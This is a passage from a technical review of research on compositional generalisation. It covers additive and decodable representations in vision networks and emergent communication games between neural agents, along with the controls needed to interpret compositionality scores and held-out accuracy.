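Accuracy rose by nine points and R² by 0.13 from the layer before the message to the layer after it. Accuracy rose more, by almost 14 points, in the β-VAE without a penalty, so a gain in accuracy doesn't require a discrete message. The message network has a clearer advantage in R², which fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in the β-VAE. The layer after the message also led on dSprites with only 100 labels. Its lead on MPI3D grew when Xu and colleagues trained the autoencoders on 5% of the images instead of 10%.

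It is less clear which feature of the message helped. In further tests on MPI3D, Xu and colleagues found that generalisation got worse when messages had a fixed length, and worse still when the network always chose the most probable symbol instead of sampling one. Sampling adds noise during training, so some of the benefit may come from noise rather than from discrete symbols.

A tight limit on information doesn't explain the benefit either. Identifying one of MPI3D's 1,036,800 combinations takes about 20 bits. The narrowest channel tested allowed eight symbols from a vocabulary of 128, or 56 bits, and wider channels generally worked better.

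### Scores for structure did not predict generalisation

Raising β tended to improve the standard disentanglement scores, especially on dSprites, but made generalisation worse. Xu and colleagues used four scores, including the mutual information gap and the measure that Eastwood and colleagues developed into DCI-ES. The only positive correlation with generalisation was a weak one for the second of these on MPI3D.

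The linear readout probably did not cause the failure. When Xu and colleagues gave it the true property values, it scored 100% on both kinds of task. With the squares of those values, it still reached 94.7% accuracy and a perfect R². If the ten numbers had separated the properties in a similarly simple way, the readout should have succeeded. The penalty thus improved the scores without separating the properties in a way that would have helped a readout.

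For messages, Xu and colleagues measured topographic similarity and found that its rank correlation with generalisation was below 0.5. This is weaker evidence against structure scores in general, partly because the layer after the message scored close to 100% on dSprites, which left little variation for any score to predict. The result also does not apply to PosDis. Chaabouni and colleagues found in their own games that languages with a high PosDis were very likely to generalise. They did not find this for topographic similarity.

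Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers who care about generalisation to new combinations should measure it directly.

#### How new the combinations were

The dSprites measurement is less strict than it sounds, because the split was random. For any image, 78 others differ from it in only one property, and about eight of these will be in the training set. Every pair of property values almost certainly occurs there too, since even the rarest pairs, those of two position coordinates, have 180 images each, of which about 18 are used for training. In the ramp game, by contrast, some pairs of elasticity and friction never occur in training.

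Whether a combination was new made hardly any difference. In the message network, readouts from every layer scored within one point of their test results on images that were in the autoencoder's training set but not among the 500 with labels. The study therefore mostly measures how well a readout generalises from a few labels. The readout must still do some recombining, since 500 labelled images can show at most 500 of the 1,024 possible positions.

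### Decodable and additive representations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) took two properties with n values each and paired each value with only k values of the other property in training. They tested on the remaining n(n − k) combinations. Kaszyński's Latin square is the case where n = 5 and k = 4.

**Decodability**, one of the two qualities of a representation distinguished here, is the accuracy of linear probes trained on examples of all the combinations. It shows whether suitable weights exist, but not whether a probe could learn them from examples of only some combinations.

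**Additive structure** means that the representation of a combination is the sum of one vector for each value. For an object with colour c and shape s,

h ≈ u_c + v_s

The score is the share of variance that the best such sums explain:

R²_add = 1 − E‖h − (u_c + v_s)‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

This is the same as reverse predictivity with a separate vector for each value of a property. The result therefore doesn't depend on how the researcher numbers the values. That dependence was a weakness of reverse predictivity for properties such as angles.

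It doesn't depend on the choice of axes either. The two activations elasticity plus friction and elasticity minus friction can be written as

(e + f, e − f) = e(1, 1) + f(1, −1)

so R²_add is 1, although scores tied to single activations, such as D, are 0. Additive structure thus captures a kind of separation between properties that such scores miss.

A small example shows how a representation can be decodable but not additive. Suppose a network produces two activations, with these values for three objects:

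red circle (0, 0), blue circle (1, 0), red square (0, 1)

If the representation is additive, a blue square must be at (1, 1). A colour probe trained on the first three objects, with the widest possible margin between the colours, puts its boundary where the first activation is ½, so it classifies the blue square correctly.

If the blue square is at (0, 2) instead, the same probe classifies it as red. Colour is still decodable, because twice the first activation plus the second gives 0 and 1 for the red objects and 2 for both blue ones. But nothing in the training data favoured these weights. R²_add is 0.86 here, so even a fairly high score doesn't guarantee success on new combinations.

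### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh trained ResNet-50 image networks from scratch on several sets of simple images. When each property had three values, and each value appeared in training with two values of the other property, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations. On new combinations, accuracy at recognising coloured digits was about 78 percentage points lower.

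Using four times as many images of the same combinations left gaps of 60 to 80 points. However, this test used only one partner per value. If every red object is a circle and every circle is red, a network can't learn from any number of such images whether the label "red" refers to colour or shape. More images also didn't improve generalisation in a fairer experiment on MPI3D, which used two partners per value.

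Showing more combinations did help. With 60,000 images of coloured digits in both cases, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 66% to 95% when the share of combinations in training rose from 40% to 80%. Across several datasets, the networks went through three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | Decodability | Additive structure | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | below 80% | weak | near chance |
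| 25–75% | about 100% | emerging | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | about 100% | R²_add above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

Decodability barely differs between the second and third phases, so a probe trained on every combination would miss the change. The main point in the abstract of *Beyond Decodability*, an earlier version of the work, is that networks trained from scratch are often decodable without being additive. The accuracies are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its score on the test set. The experiments also don't show that additive structure causes the better generalisation, since seeing more combinations may improve a network in other ways.

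### Why a few combinations can be enough

If a representation is additive, one can calculate what it looks like for combinations that never occurred. Take three colours and three shapes, and let h₁₂ be the average representation of objects with colour 1 and shape 2. Suppose that training includes two combinations for each value:

(1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3), (3, 1)

The combination of colour 1 and shape 3 is missing, but

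h₁₃ = h₁₂ − h₂₂ + h₂₃

because (u₁ + v₂) − (u₂ + v₂) + (u₂ + v₃) = u₁ + v₃. Longer chains of this kind fill in the whole grid for any number of values. With 14 values per property, 28 combinations are enough to calculate all 196.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh use this to prove that two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that is correct on all the others. One could add a fixed vector to every colour and subtract it from every shape without changing any sum, so the equations don't determine every value's vector uniquely, contrary to a claim in their proof. The result still holds, because the classifier depends only on the sums.

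The proof requires the representation to be exactly additive and other sources of variation to be balanced across the training combinations. The vectors for all the values must also span 2n − 1 dimensions, which is nine for properties with five levels each. This last condition can fail for ordered properties. If elasticity moves the representation along one line and friction along another, the levels vary in only two dimensions. A linear readout can still identify every level, as it did for the unwrapped sums and differences of elasticity and friction. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers expect it can be relaxed.

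#### Why the directions matter

The proof shows how to construct a good classifier, but ordinary probe training may not find it. Consider another four objects:

red circle (0, 0), blue circle (1, 0), red square (−2, 1), blue square (−1, 1)

This representation is perfectly additive, because changing red to blue always adds (1, 0) and changing a circle to a square always adds (−2, 1). Yet a maximum-margin colour probe trained on the first three objects again puts its boundary where the first activation is ½, and it classifies the blue square as red. The first activation plus twice the second would separate the colours perfectly. The probe fails because the colour and shape directions are not at right angles, so changing the blue circle to a square moves it across the probe's boundary.

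*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) studies linear probes for properties with two values. The probes are trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, using any training set of a permitted kind, such as one combination plus those that differ from it in exactly one property. The paper proves that every such probe is right on all combinations, and gives the same probabilities whichever training set it had, if and only if the representation is additive and the directions for different properties are at right angles.

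Requiring identical probabilities is a strong condition. Uselis and colleagues show that without it, a linear probe can classify every combination correctly even though the representation is not additive, however many values each property has. Correct answers on new combinations are therefore evidence that a readout generalises, but they don't prove that the representation is additive.

### Partial structure in pretrained networks

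Pretrained networks fall between the extremes. In the 2025 experiments, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh estimated each value's vector from two combinations containing that value, then used the vectors to classify the remaining combinations. Accuracy was above 90% for some properties, such as the background in rendered scenes of animals, but much lower for others. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on properties related to shape.

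They also trained ordinary probes on a set of abstract shapes with 14 values per property. The table gives accuracy on unseen combinations, first for a linear probe and then for a nonlinear one.

| Backbone | 25% of combinations in training | 93% of combinations in training |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 large | 68% / 70% | 86% / 95% |
| CLIP | 61% / 64% | 76% / 84% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 59% / 55% | 79% / 82% |

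The backbones were frozen, so the extra combinations improved only the probes. The nonlinear probe gained more from them, and with DINOv2 its lead over the linear probe grew from two points to nine. The features therefore contained some information about the properties that a linear probe couldn't use, even after training on nearly every combination.

In 2026, Uselis and colleagues measured additive structure more widely, across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO model families. They kept only the part of the representation that linear probes used, then rescaled it so that each direction had the same variance. Their measure of additive structure, R²_add, was between 0.4 and 0.6 for pretrained networks. For an untrained network it ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 depending on the dataset, and the pretrained networks scored higher on every dataset.

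The rescaling prevents a few dominant directions from inflating the score. In one constructed example, the representation contains no information about the second property but has an R²_add of 0.991, because the first property accounts for nearly all the variance. Rescaling lowers this to 0.564, so a representation can still get a moderate score when it contains no information about one of the properties.

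These adjustments probably help explain an apparent conflict with Kutluozen and colleagues, who found that the properties in dSprites accounted for far more of the variance in an untrained network than in DINOv3. They counted all the variance, including whatever DINOv3 encodes besides those properties, whereas Uselis and colleagues first discarded what the probes did not use. The two studies also used different untrained networks.

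Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. Networks with a higher R²_add also did better on the new combinations, and the untrained network was consistently near the bottom on both measures. The directions for different properties were closer to right angles in the pretrained networks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09–0.12 compared with 0.32 in the untrained network. The correlation doesn't prove that additive structure causes better generalisation, because a network that barely encodes one of the properties could do badly on both measures.

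### What probes can test without a game

Probes tested on held-out combinations can do more than Kaszyński suggests. Kaszyński argues that probes provide no compositional structure, because one can't query a single property, remove one factor or transfer a frozen probe to a question about two properties. But with one probe per property, withholding pairs tests whether the probe for one property still works when the other takes an unfamiliar value, and lowering k shows how many combinations the probe needs.

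Measuring additive structure gives further evidence of how a representation is organised. If the vectors for elasticity and friction lie at right angles, a researcher can remove the elasticity directions and check whether friction is still readable. This test is the continuous equivalent of blanking a message position, and it requires no sender or receiver.

Kaszyński's collision study tested this by scoring predictions of ball B's speed on held-out combinations. Predictions read directly from V-JEPA 2's features were better than those read from the messages, so the features supported generalisation to new combinations before any sender had turned them into symbols. With k = 2, however, training would cover only 40% of the combinations, rather than the 80% covered with k = 4, and a readout would depend much more on how the features are organised.

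Probing can't show how much of this information fits into a few symbols, or whether a sender will give each property its own position. But it could help explain differences between backbones, such as why the large DINOv2 led to fewer compositional codes on the collision videos than the small one. Kaszyński doesn't report additive structure for either. If the large version's features were less additive, or its directions for mass and restitution were further from perpendicular, that would suggest the difference comes from the representation. If the two versions scored the same, the senders' training would be the more likely cause.

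## Communication games that succeed without concepts or without composition

A sender and receiver can do well at a game even when their messages don't mean what a researcher would expect. In one set of experiments, networks trained on photographs of objects could also communicate about random noise. In another, networks correctly described new combinations of properties using codes with almost no measurable compositional structure.

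### Photographs and noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated the game that Lazaridou and colleagues introduced in 2017, in which the sender uses one symbol to tell the receiver which of two photographs is the target. In the same-image version, the sender and receiver see the same pair, such as a beaver and a bayonet. In the different-image version, the receiver sees other photographs of the same two kinds of object. The receiver may have to pick out a different beaver from the sender's, so details of a particular picture are less useful.

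Both networks got their input from VGG, a frozen network that had learned to classify photographs. The data covered 463 kinds of object, and Bouchacourt and Baroni trained 100 pairs of networks on each version. They then used representational similarity analysis to compare how the sender, the receiver and VGG represent the same pictures:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of pictures in one network.
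2. Do the same in the other network.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two lists of similarities.

The score is 1 if both networks rank the pairs in the same order, from most to least similar. The vectors can have different lengths because the method compares only similarities. Runs counted as successful if they reached 80% accuracy.

| | Sender and receiver | Sender and VGG | Receiver and VGG |
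|---|---|---|---|
| Same image, 96 successful runs | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same image, 4 failed runs | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different images, 19 successful runs | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different images, 81 failed runs | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The successful pairs agreed closely with each other but not with VGG. Pictures of the same kind became less alike, so merging them does not explain the disagreement with VGG, even though the game would have allowed it by never requiring agents to tell two beavers apart. In the same-image game, the average similarity of such pictures on a standardised scale fell from 1.94 in VGG to 0.57 in the sender. The similarity of two avocado photographs fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that of a telephone and a cabin in a field rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

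Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise, without any further training. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Same-image test | Different-image test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-image game | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different-image game | 98% | 83% | 87% |

A simple strategy would produce this result. Suppose both networks calculate the same weighted sum, w · x, for each input x. The sender uses one symbol if the target has the higher sum and another if it has the lower, and the receiver picks the matching input. This works for almost any two inputs, whatever w measures. It needs only two symbols, and Bouchacourt and Baroni found the same patterns with vocabularies of 2 to 1,000 symbols.

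They argue that the sender compared the two inputs instead of describing the target, because its preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of noise pairs when they swapped the target. This test is not decisive, because a sender that gave each input a fixed symbol, and used all 100 symbols of its vocabulary evenly, would also change symbols in 99% of pairs. A better test would keep the target and change only the other input.

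Their conclusion that the networks had extracted no information about concepts is also too strong. In the different-image test, accuracy can exceed 50% only if the code captures something that photographs of the same kind share. This could be a typical colour or background rather than anything that defines a beaver. Success on noise shows that the code can work without such cues, but the networks may still have used them when the inputs were photographs.

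The result also gives little information about the backbone. VGG's own vectors placed pictures of the same kind close together, but the layers trained in the game lost this structure.

#### The noise test in larger games

In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, the sender sees only the target, so it can't compare the target with the alternatives. The receiver must find the target among 128 pictures, where guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. The networks could still communicate about noise unless training gave the sender and receiver differently cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of the target.

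| Training pictures | Familiar categories | New categories | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Differently altered copies | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |

When the sender and receiver shared one vision network and trained on identical copies, accuracy on noise rose to 84.7%. The pairs that did best on new categories were also the ones that succeeded on noise, so high accuracy on new categories doesn't show that a code describes objects.

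Failure on noise images doesn't prove that a communication code relies on concepts. Mahaut et al. trained small communication layers on top of frozen vision networks. Accuracy was above 95% on photographs with 64 candidates, but at chance on noise images. However, a frozen vision network may turn all noise images into nearly the same vector, in which case no code could distinguish them. Ruling this out would require checking that the vectors differ enough to identify the target.

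A related check is to look for the expected concepts in the messages. Keresztury and Bruni (2020), in *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning*, used pictures of scattered letters. The receiver had to find the picture in which the letters had the same spatial relations as in the sender's picture. The receiver chose correctly from three candidates about 90% of the time, but a classifier trained on the messages could not recover which letters were present. Keresztury and Bruni conclude that the messages described lower-level features. The classifier's failure is only weak evidence for this, because the messages in the autoencoder experiments were also hard for a classifier to read, yet a trained network could decode them.

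### Which games encourage messages about objects

In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare (2021) tested which changes to a game make messages carry more information about the object in a picture. The sender used up to five symbols to encode a small photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. The receiver had to find it among 128 photographs. One easy solution is to use messages as hash codes, labels that are computed from low-level patterns and identify a picture without describing its contents.

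Mihai and Hare tested for hash codes by looking at how the receiver ranked all 128 candidate pictures, of which an average of 13.7 belong to the target's class. If the messages describe the class, these pictures come first, and their average rank is about 7. If the messages are hash codes, the target comes first but the rest of its class is scattered at random, so the average rank for the whole class is about 60.

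They also counted how many of the top five pictures belonged to the target's class. They expected this number to approach 1 for hash codes, but by chance the other four pictures would include an average of 4 × 12.7/127 = 0.4 from that class, so the baseline should be 1.4.

| Vision network | Accuracy | Same class in top five | Average rank of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on labelled photographs, frozen | 90% | 1.86 | 46.3 |
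| Random weights, frozen | 93% | 1.69 | 51.7 |
| Trained in the game | 94% | 1.50 | 57.1 |
| Trained in the game, with differently altered copies | 72% | 2.00 | 42.4 |
| Trained in the game, and sender predicts rotation | 72% | 2.05 | 42.9 |
| Trained in the game, with both changes | 53% | 2.22 | 37.2 |

With a vision network trained only in the basic game, the messages were close to pure hash codes. Using altered copies made the messages more informative about the class, as did adding a second task in which the sender had to work out how far its picture had been rotated. Rotating the picture without adding this task had little effect on a network trained only in the basic game. Even the best average rank, 37.2, is closer to that of hash codes than to that of a code for classes.

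The games whose messages carried the most information about class had the lowest accuracy. Accuracy is also a poor measure here of what a backbone has learned, because a frozen network with random weights gave slightly higher accuracy than the pretrained one. A communication test therefore needs an untrained baseline for the same reason a probe does.

### Generalisation without a high compositionality score

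Chaabouni and colleagues gave the sender a list of properties instead of pictures, and the receiver had to reconstruct the list. Objects had two to four properties with 4 to 100 values each, and messages had three to eight symbols. They held out a random 10% of the combinations and analysed only runs that were nearly perfect on the rest.

Whether a pair generalised depended mostly on the number of possible objects, which had a rank correlation of 0.86 with held-out accuracy. Held-out accuracy was zero when objects had two properties with ten possible values each.

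More training data does not fully explain this. In one control, Chaabouni and colleagues always sampled 10,000 objects, but from larger and larger grids. Accuracy on new combinations was 92.7% with 100 values per property, 66.7% with 140, and 22.8% with 200. In the larger grids, each value appeared in training with a smaller share of the other property's values, so the networks had less evidence that the properties vary independently.

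Compositionality scores, by contrast, barely predicted generalisation. Chaabouni and colleagues checked whether PosDis, BosDis and TopSim correlated with held-out accuracy in each of 141 combinations of object and message sizes. At least one of the three scores correlated significantly at the 1% level in only four combinations, and one would expect about four false positives by chance in 423 tests.

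However, these tests could detect only very strong relationships. Most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a rank correlation must be at least about 0.8 to be significant at this level. The tests would usually have missed a correlation like the 0.43 between PosDis and accuracy in the ramp game.

The range of scores among successful codes is better evidence that a code with a low score can still work on new combinations. In the setting with two 100-valued properties and three-symbol messages, codes with over 98% held-out accuracy had PosDis values from 0.02 to 0.72 and TopSim values from 0.11 to 0.64. But across all settings, 90% of codes with a PosDis above 0.5 had a held-out accuracy above 80%, compared with 11% of codes with a TopSim above 0.5.

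#### How a partly mixed code works

Chaabouni and colleagues examined one of these codes, which had a PosDis of 0.70 and a held-out accuracy above 99%. They shuffled symbols between messages and checked what the receiver could still recover.

| Symbols left in place | First property | Second property |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1% | 3% |
| Second only | 1% | 68% |
| Third only | 89% | 1% |
| First and second | 1% | 100% |
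| First and third | 100% | 3% |

The second and third symbols each mostly stood for one property, but some of their values were ambiguous. The first symbol resolved the ambiguity, although it carried almost no information by itself. A second code, with a PosDis of 0.05, generalised to new combinations equally well but was not addressable, because no single symbol let the receiver identify either property more than 8% of the time.

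#### New receivers

Held-out accuracy measures a sender together with the receiver that trained with it. Chaabouni and colleagues separated the two by training new receivers with senders from pairs that had reached at least 80% held-out accuracy, and found that compositional codes were easier to learn. The rank correlation between PosDis, a measure of compositionality, and the new receivers' held-out accuracy was 0.80 for receivers of the original design, 0.55 for smaller ones and 0.50 for feed-forward ones. The correlation between PosDis and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original design and 0.71 for smaller ones.

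A mixed code can work well for its original receiver and still be difficult for others to learn. The benefit of a compositional code was less clear with long messages, as many of the correlations were no longer significant when messages had 12 symbols.

### Hand-built codes and the choice of task

Codes from trained senders can differ in many ways besides compositionality, so Kharitonov and Baroni wrote the codes themselves. They wrote the original 31-level versions of code A, which sends the two properties, and code B, which sends their sum and difference.

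They trained receivers on three tasks and held out a random fifth of the objects. The table gives accuracy on the held-out objects for one type of recurrent network and, in brackets, the number of passes it took to learn the training set.

| Task | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Report the two properties | 97% (5) | 8% (20) |
| Report their sum and difference, modulo 31 | 6% (20) | 97% (6) |
| Report other mixtures of the two, modulo 31 | 0% (30) | 0% (27) |

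Each code was easy to learn and generalised well when its symbols matched the answers the task required. Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that compositionality has no special advantage independent of the task, and researchers should perhaps aim directly for fast learning and good generalisation.

*Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (Auersperger and Pecina, 2022) accepts this result but questions its practical importance. It argues that the same underlying factors matter in many situations. Languages have a word for water, for example, because it is more useful than a word meaning "water when the wind is blowing". This reply is reasonable for physical properties, since many questions depend on a ball's elasticity, but it is hard to think of one that depends on the sum of its elasticity and friction levels modulo 5. A claim that information is reusable still has to state the range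 of tasks it covers.

### A harder test of generalisation

Auersperger and Pecina mainly object that random test sets hide the benefits of compositionality. When 90% of combinations are in training, each value of one property occurs with most values of the other. A network may then do well on the remaining 10% without learning how the parts combine.

They repeated the game with two 100-valued properties but made one value, 0, rare. Training included only three objects with a 0, namely (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The hard test set contained the other 196 objects with a 0, and an easier test set contained a random tenth of the objects without a 0. They compared the original networks with a design that used a modified attention mechanism and had worked well on other tests of compositional generalisation.

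| | Original networks | Modified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out combinations | 91% | 98% |
| Combinations with the rare value | 0% | 42% |
| PosDis | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| TopSim | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| BosDis | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Runs succeeded on the hard test only if they had a high PosDis or TopSim, but many runs that scored high on these measures failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation. Chaabouni and colleagues had suggested that it is sufficient but not necessary.

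The experiment shows that a random test can miss a large difference, but it doesn't establish that compositionality is necessary. The two designs differ in how they process messages as well as in the codes they produce. Auersperger and Pecina also calculated the scores from messages about the hard test objects. If a sender encodes the rare value badly, both the score and the accuracy can fall, so the score doesn't independently explain the failure.

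Another of their experiments shows that a communication test can fail because of its receiver, even when the code is perfectly compositional. Given hand-written, fully compositional messages, the modified receiver got 100% on combinations with the rare value, but the original one averaged only 44%. Shrinking the original receiver raised this to 81%.

### Synonyms and free word order

Another reply is that the scores are too strict. In *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, Conklin and Smith point out that human languages are compositional but far from regular, with several words for one meaning, words with several meanings, flexible word order, and forms such as "went" that combine an action with a tense.

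Synonyms alone can lower PosDis. Suppose code A has two interchangeable symbols for each level of each property and uses one of them at random. Each position now has ten equally common symbols, with an entropy of 3.32 bits, but still carries only 2.32 bits about its property. PosDis falls from 1 to 2.32/3.32 = 0.70, although anyone who knows the symbols can read each property as easily as before. Kaszyński's version stays at 1 because it divides by the information about the property. TopSim falls too, because objects with the same elasticity may now have different symbols for it.

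Conklin and Smith measure each kind of variation separately. For synonymy, they find the position where the symbols used for a given value have the lowest entropy, then divide that entropy by the largest possible entropy. In the example, this gives 1/3.32 = 0.30. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of codes optimised for humans and language models, discusses these measures because TopSim alone can be an incomplete measure.

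Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), describes the experiments in full. Networks used messages of up to six symbols to describe simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, each with 25 possible values. Networks of all three sizes scored over 97% on random held-out sentences, and averaged between 73% and 82% on a harder test set, chosen to make its combinations differ as much as possible from those in training. But their codes had low compositionality scores, and average PosDis fell from 0.24 in the smallest networks to 0.08 in the largest. More regular codes generalised better early in training, but this relationship disappeared later.

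Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, review this debate and attribute the missing correlation in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments to a flaw in TopSim. They say that compositional structure reliably emerges and helps generalisation once variation is taken into account. These claims go beyond the results of Conklin and Smith, whose own measures of variation stopped predicting generalisation late in training. Chaabouni and colleagues had also used PosDis and BosDis, not only TopSim.

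The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Conklin and Smith treat successful generalisation as the sign that a code is compositional. Under that definition, their experiments can't show that codes need compositionality to generalise, because any code that generalises counts as compositional.

The kind of variation matters for Kaszyński's purposes because synonyms don't stop a researcher from reading or blanking one property at a known position, but entanglement, where several parts of the meaning share positions, does. On Conklin and Smith's scale from 0 to 1, entanglement averaged 0.54 in the smallest networks and 0.80 in the largest. These codes may be compositional in the way human languages are, but they are not clearly addressable.

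Galke and Raviv find stronger evidence that structure helps in experiments that train learners on existing languages. In a 2023 study by Galke and colleagues, small recurrent networks and GPT-3 generalised better when they learned more structured artificial languages, as humans had in an earlier study. These findings agree with the results for new receivers.

### Frequent and rare objects

All these experiments summarise a code with one score, but a code can be more regular for some objects than for others. In English, the most common verbs are often irregular. In *Frequency & Compositionality in Emergent Communication*, Sevestre and Dupoux (2025) looked for a similar pattern in a reconstruction game with a million possible objects.

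The objects had six properties with ten values each. The probability of a property's k-th most common value was proportional to k^−α. With α = 1, the most common value of a property occurs ten times as often as the rarest, so an object with the most common value of every property occurs 10⁶ times as often as one with the rarest value of every property.

When some values were more common than others, TopSim was about 0.28 for objects with only common values and 0.38 for objects with only rare values. When all values were equally common, both groups scored about 0.28 or 0.29. Making the frequencies more unequal raised TopSim for objects with only rare values to about 0.45 and lowered accuracy on them to about 94%. Within the same code, the networks described the objects with higher TopSim less accurately.

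Sevestre and Dupoux attribute the pattern to limited exposure. A network can memorise messages for objects it sees often, but it has to describe rare ones by combining familiar parts. Two further experiments, with three properties of 100 values each, support this. With much longer training, accuracy on rare objects caught up and the difference in TopSim became much smaller. Resetting the receiver, which limits how much each new receiver sees, raised TopSim for all groups.

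They used only TopSim, however, so the messages for frequent objects may simply contain more synonyms. Measuring synonymy and entanglement separately for frequent and rare objects would distinguish this from a real loss of structure.

The ramp and collision videos include every combination equally often, so they don't test this effect. In natural video, some combinations are much more common than others, and a compositionality score could depend on which objects a researcher includes.

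### Matching controls to results

Each of these results is open to a different objection, so no single control is enough.

| Result | Possible problem | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy in the game | The messages may identify inputs by low-level details | Noise inputs, or different views of the target for sender and receiver |
| High accuracy on held-out combinations | The combinations may be too similar to those in training | Values that occur in very few training combinations |
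| High accuracy with the original receiver | Other receivers may be unable to learn the code | New receivers trained on a frozen sender |
| High compositionality score | The messages may omit a property that the task requires | Separate accuracy for each property |
| Low compositionality score | The code may use synonyms or flexible order | Separate measures of each kind of variation |

The noise control doesn't transfer directly to Kaszyński's comparison games. In a target-finding game, a round played on noise still has a correct answer, because the target is whichever input the sender received. But a round that asks which ball is more elastic has no correct answer if both inputs are noise. Arbitrary hash codes are also less of a concern in a comparison game, because they wouldn't put new balls in the right order.

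The greater risk there is a visual cue that happens to correlate with the property. One could test for this in the collision videos by ending each clip just before the impact and running the game again. The balls look the same and their speeds have not yet changed, so the shortened clips should contain no information about mass or elasticity. If accuracy were still above chance, the messages would have to depend on some other cue. The clips would have to be shortened before V-JEPA 2 encodes them, because it processes all the frames together.

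## Which parts of the communication test do the work

Like a probe, a communication test uses labels to read frozen features, but it adds several parts. In Kaszyński's ramp game, these are a trained encoder, a channel of discrete symbols in separate positions, a loss based on two chosen properties, and receivers that are reset every 40 passes. None of these parts can supply information about a new ball that the features lack, because the features are the sender's only input. But any of them could cause a message to be neatly divided. One can test this by removing a part, or by running the same parts on features that no training has organised.

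### What the added parts contribute

The encoder is the largest part of the sender. With the small DINOv2, it has at least 131,000 weights, while a linear probe on one frame has 1,925. Because the encoder is pretrained, the message heads also start from a vector that already favours the two properties.

The other parts mostly affect how the message is organised. Resetting the receivers made compositional codes more common on the ramp without improving average accuracy, and continuous messages about collisions were almost as selective as discrete ones. Slots and resets can also help without a sender or receiver. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) splits an ordinary vision network into a backbone and a task head, divides the backbone's output into slots (groups of numbers that each behave like a soft symbol), and repeatedly resets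 and relearns the representation. This improved generalisation to new combinations on several controlled image datasets. The backbone was trainable, so the result doesn't carry over directly to frozen features.

Kaszyński has one experiment that comes close to a control with an untrained backbone. Four senders describe a weight bouncing on a spring, whose position at time t is

x(t) = A e^(−γt) cos(ωt)

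where γ depends on the damping and ω on both the damping and the spring's stiffness. Each sender gets the position and velocity at a single moment, after a frozen network with random weights has turned them into 384 numbers. The messages got both comparisons right 93.8% of the time, and their specialisation ratio was 0.946, the highest in the study and well above the 0.688 for DINOv2 on the ramp. So senders can specialise almost completely without a pretrained backbone.

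Some of this specialisation came from how the experimenter divided the observations among the senders. The first sender receives the spring's state at t = 0, when the position is A and the velocity is −γA. These two numbers determine γ but contain no information about stiffness, so the sender could only report damping, and its role was settled before training began. Its specialisation was 0.992. It still reported only damping when Kaszyński replaced the random network with repeated copies of the two numbers, although the average ratio for all four senders fell to 0.52. The division of observations can't be the whole explanation on the ramp, where the codes stayed compositional when senders got random frames.

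Random features also produced the clearest failure. When four senders each saw a quarter of a drawing and had to communicate the number and average size of its shapes, they got both comparisons right 50.4% of the time, while a direct reader without messages reached 94.7%. They compared numbers correctly 87.9% of the time but sizes only 57.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The information was available and the game had the same parts as before, so neither success nor failure in the game directly measures the features.

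### A codebook without a task

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) removed the task, the receiver and the labels. Frozen V-JEPA 2 turned each of 48 short videos into 1,568 vectors, one for each small patch of the picture over two frames. A trained linear projection shortened each vector to 256 numbers, and a codebook assigned it to the nearest of eight reference vectors. The index of that reference vector is the patch's symbol, and a video's symbol is the most common one among its patches.

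Liu compared pairs of activities that differ in some physical respect and measured how much a video's symbol reveals about which activity it shows.

| Physical contrast | Activities | Reported information |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp angle | Archery and bowling | 0.036 bits |
| Object geometry | Kite flying and high jump | 0.036 bits |
| Motion over time | Marching and archery | 0.117 bits |

Liu reports that all three differences are highly significant, with p-values of about 0.0001 or less. The figures can be checked, because the paper also gives the share of videos with each symbol. All the archery videos got symbol 5, as did about 90% of the bowling videos, and the rest of the bowling videos got symbol 4. With ten videos per activity, this means that a single bowling video differed. The information is then

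0.199 − 0.163 = 0.036

in nats, so the correct figure in bits is 0.052. The marching videos split seven, two and one over three symbols, which gives 0.117 nats, or 0.169 bits. The maximum for two equally common activities is 1 bit, not the 3 bits that Liu uses for comparison.

The results are no longer significant when each video counts once. The reported p-value for archery and bowling, 0.000119, matches a chi-squared test with the usual continuity correction in which each of the 20 videos counts 16 times. An exact test on the 20 videos gives p = 1 for archery and bowling, and p = 0.21 for marching and archery. Liu acknowledges that the test treats dependent observations as independent and that a test with shuffled labels would be better.

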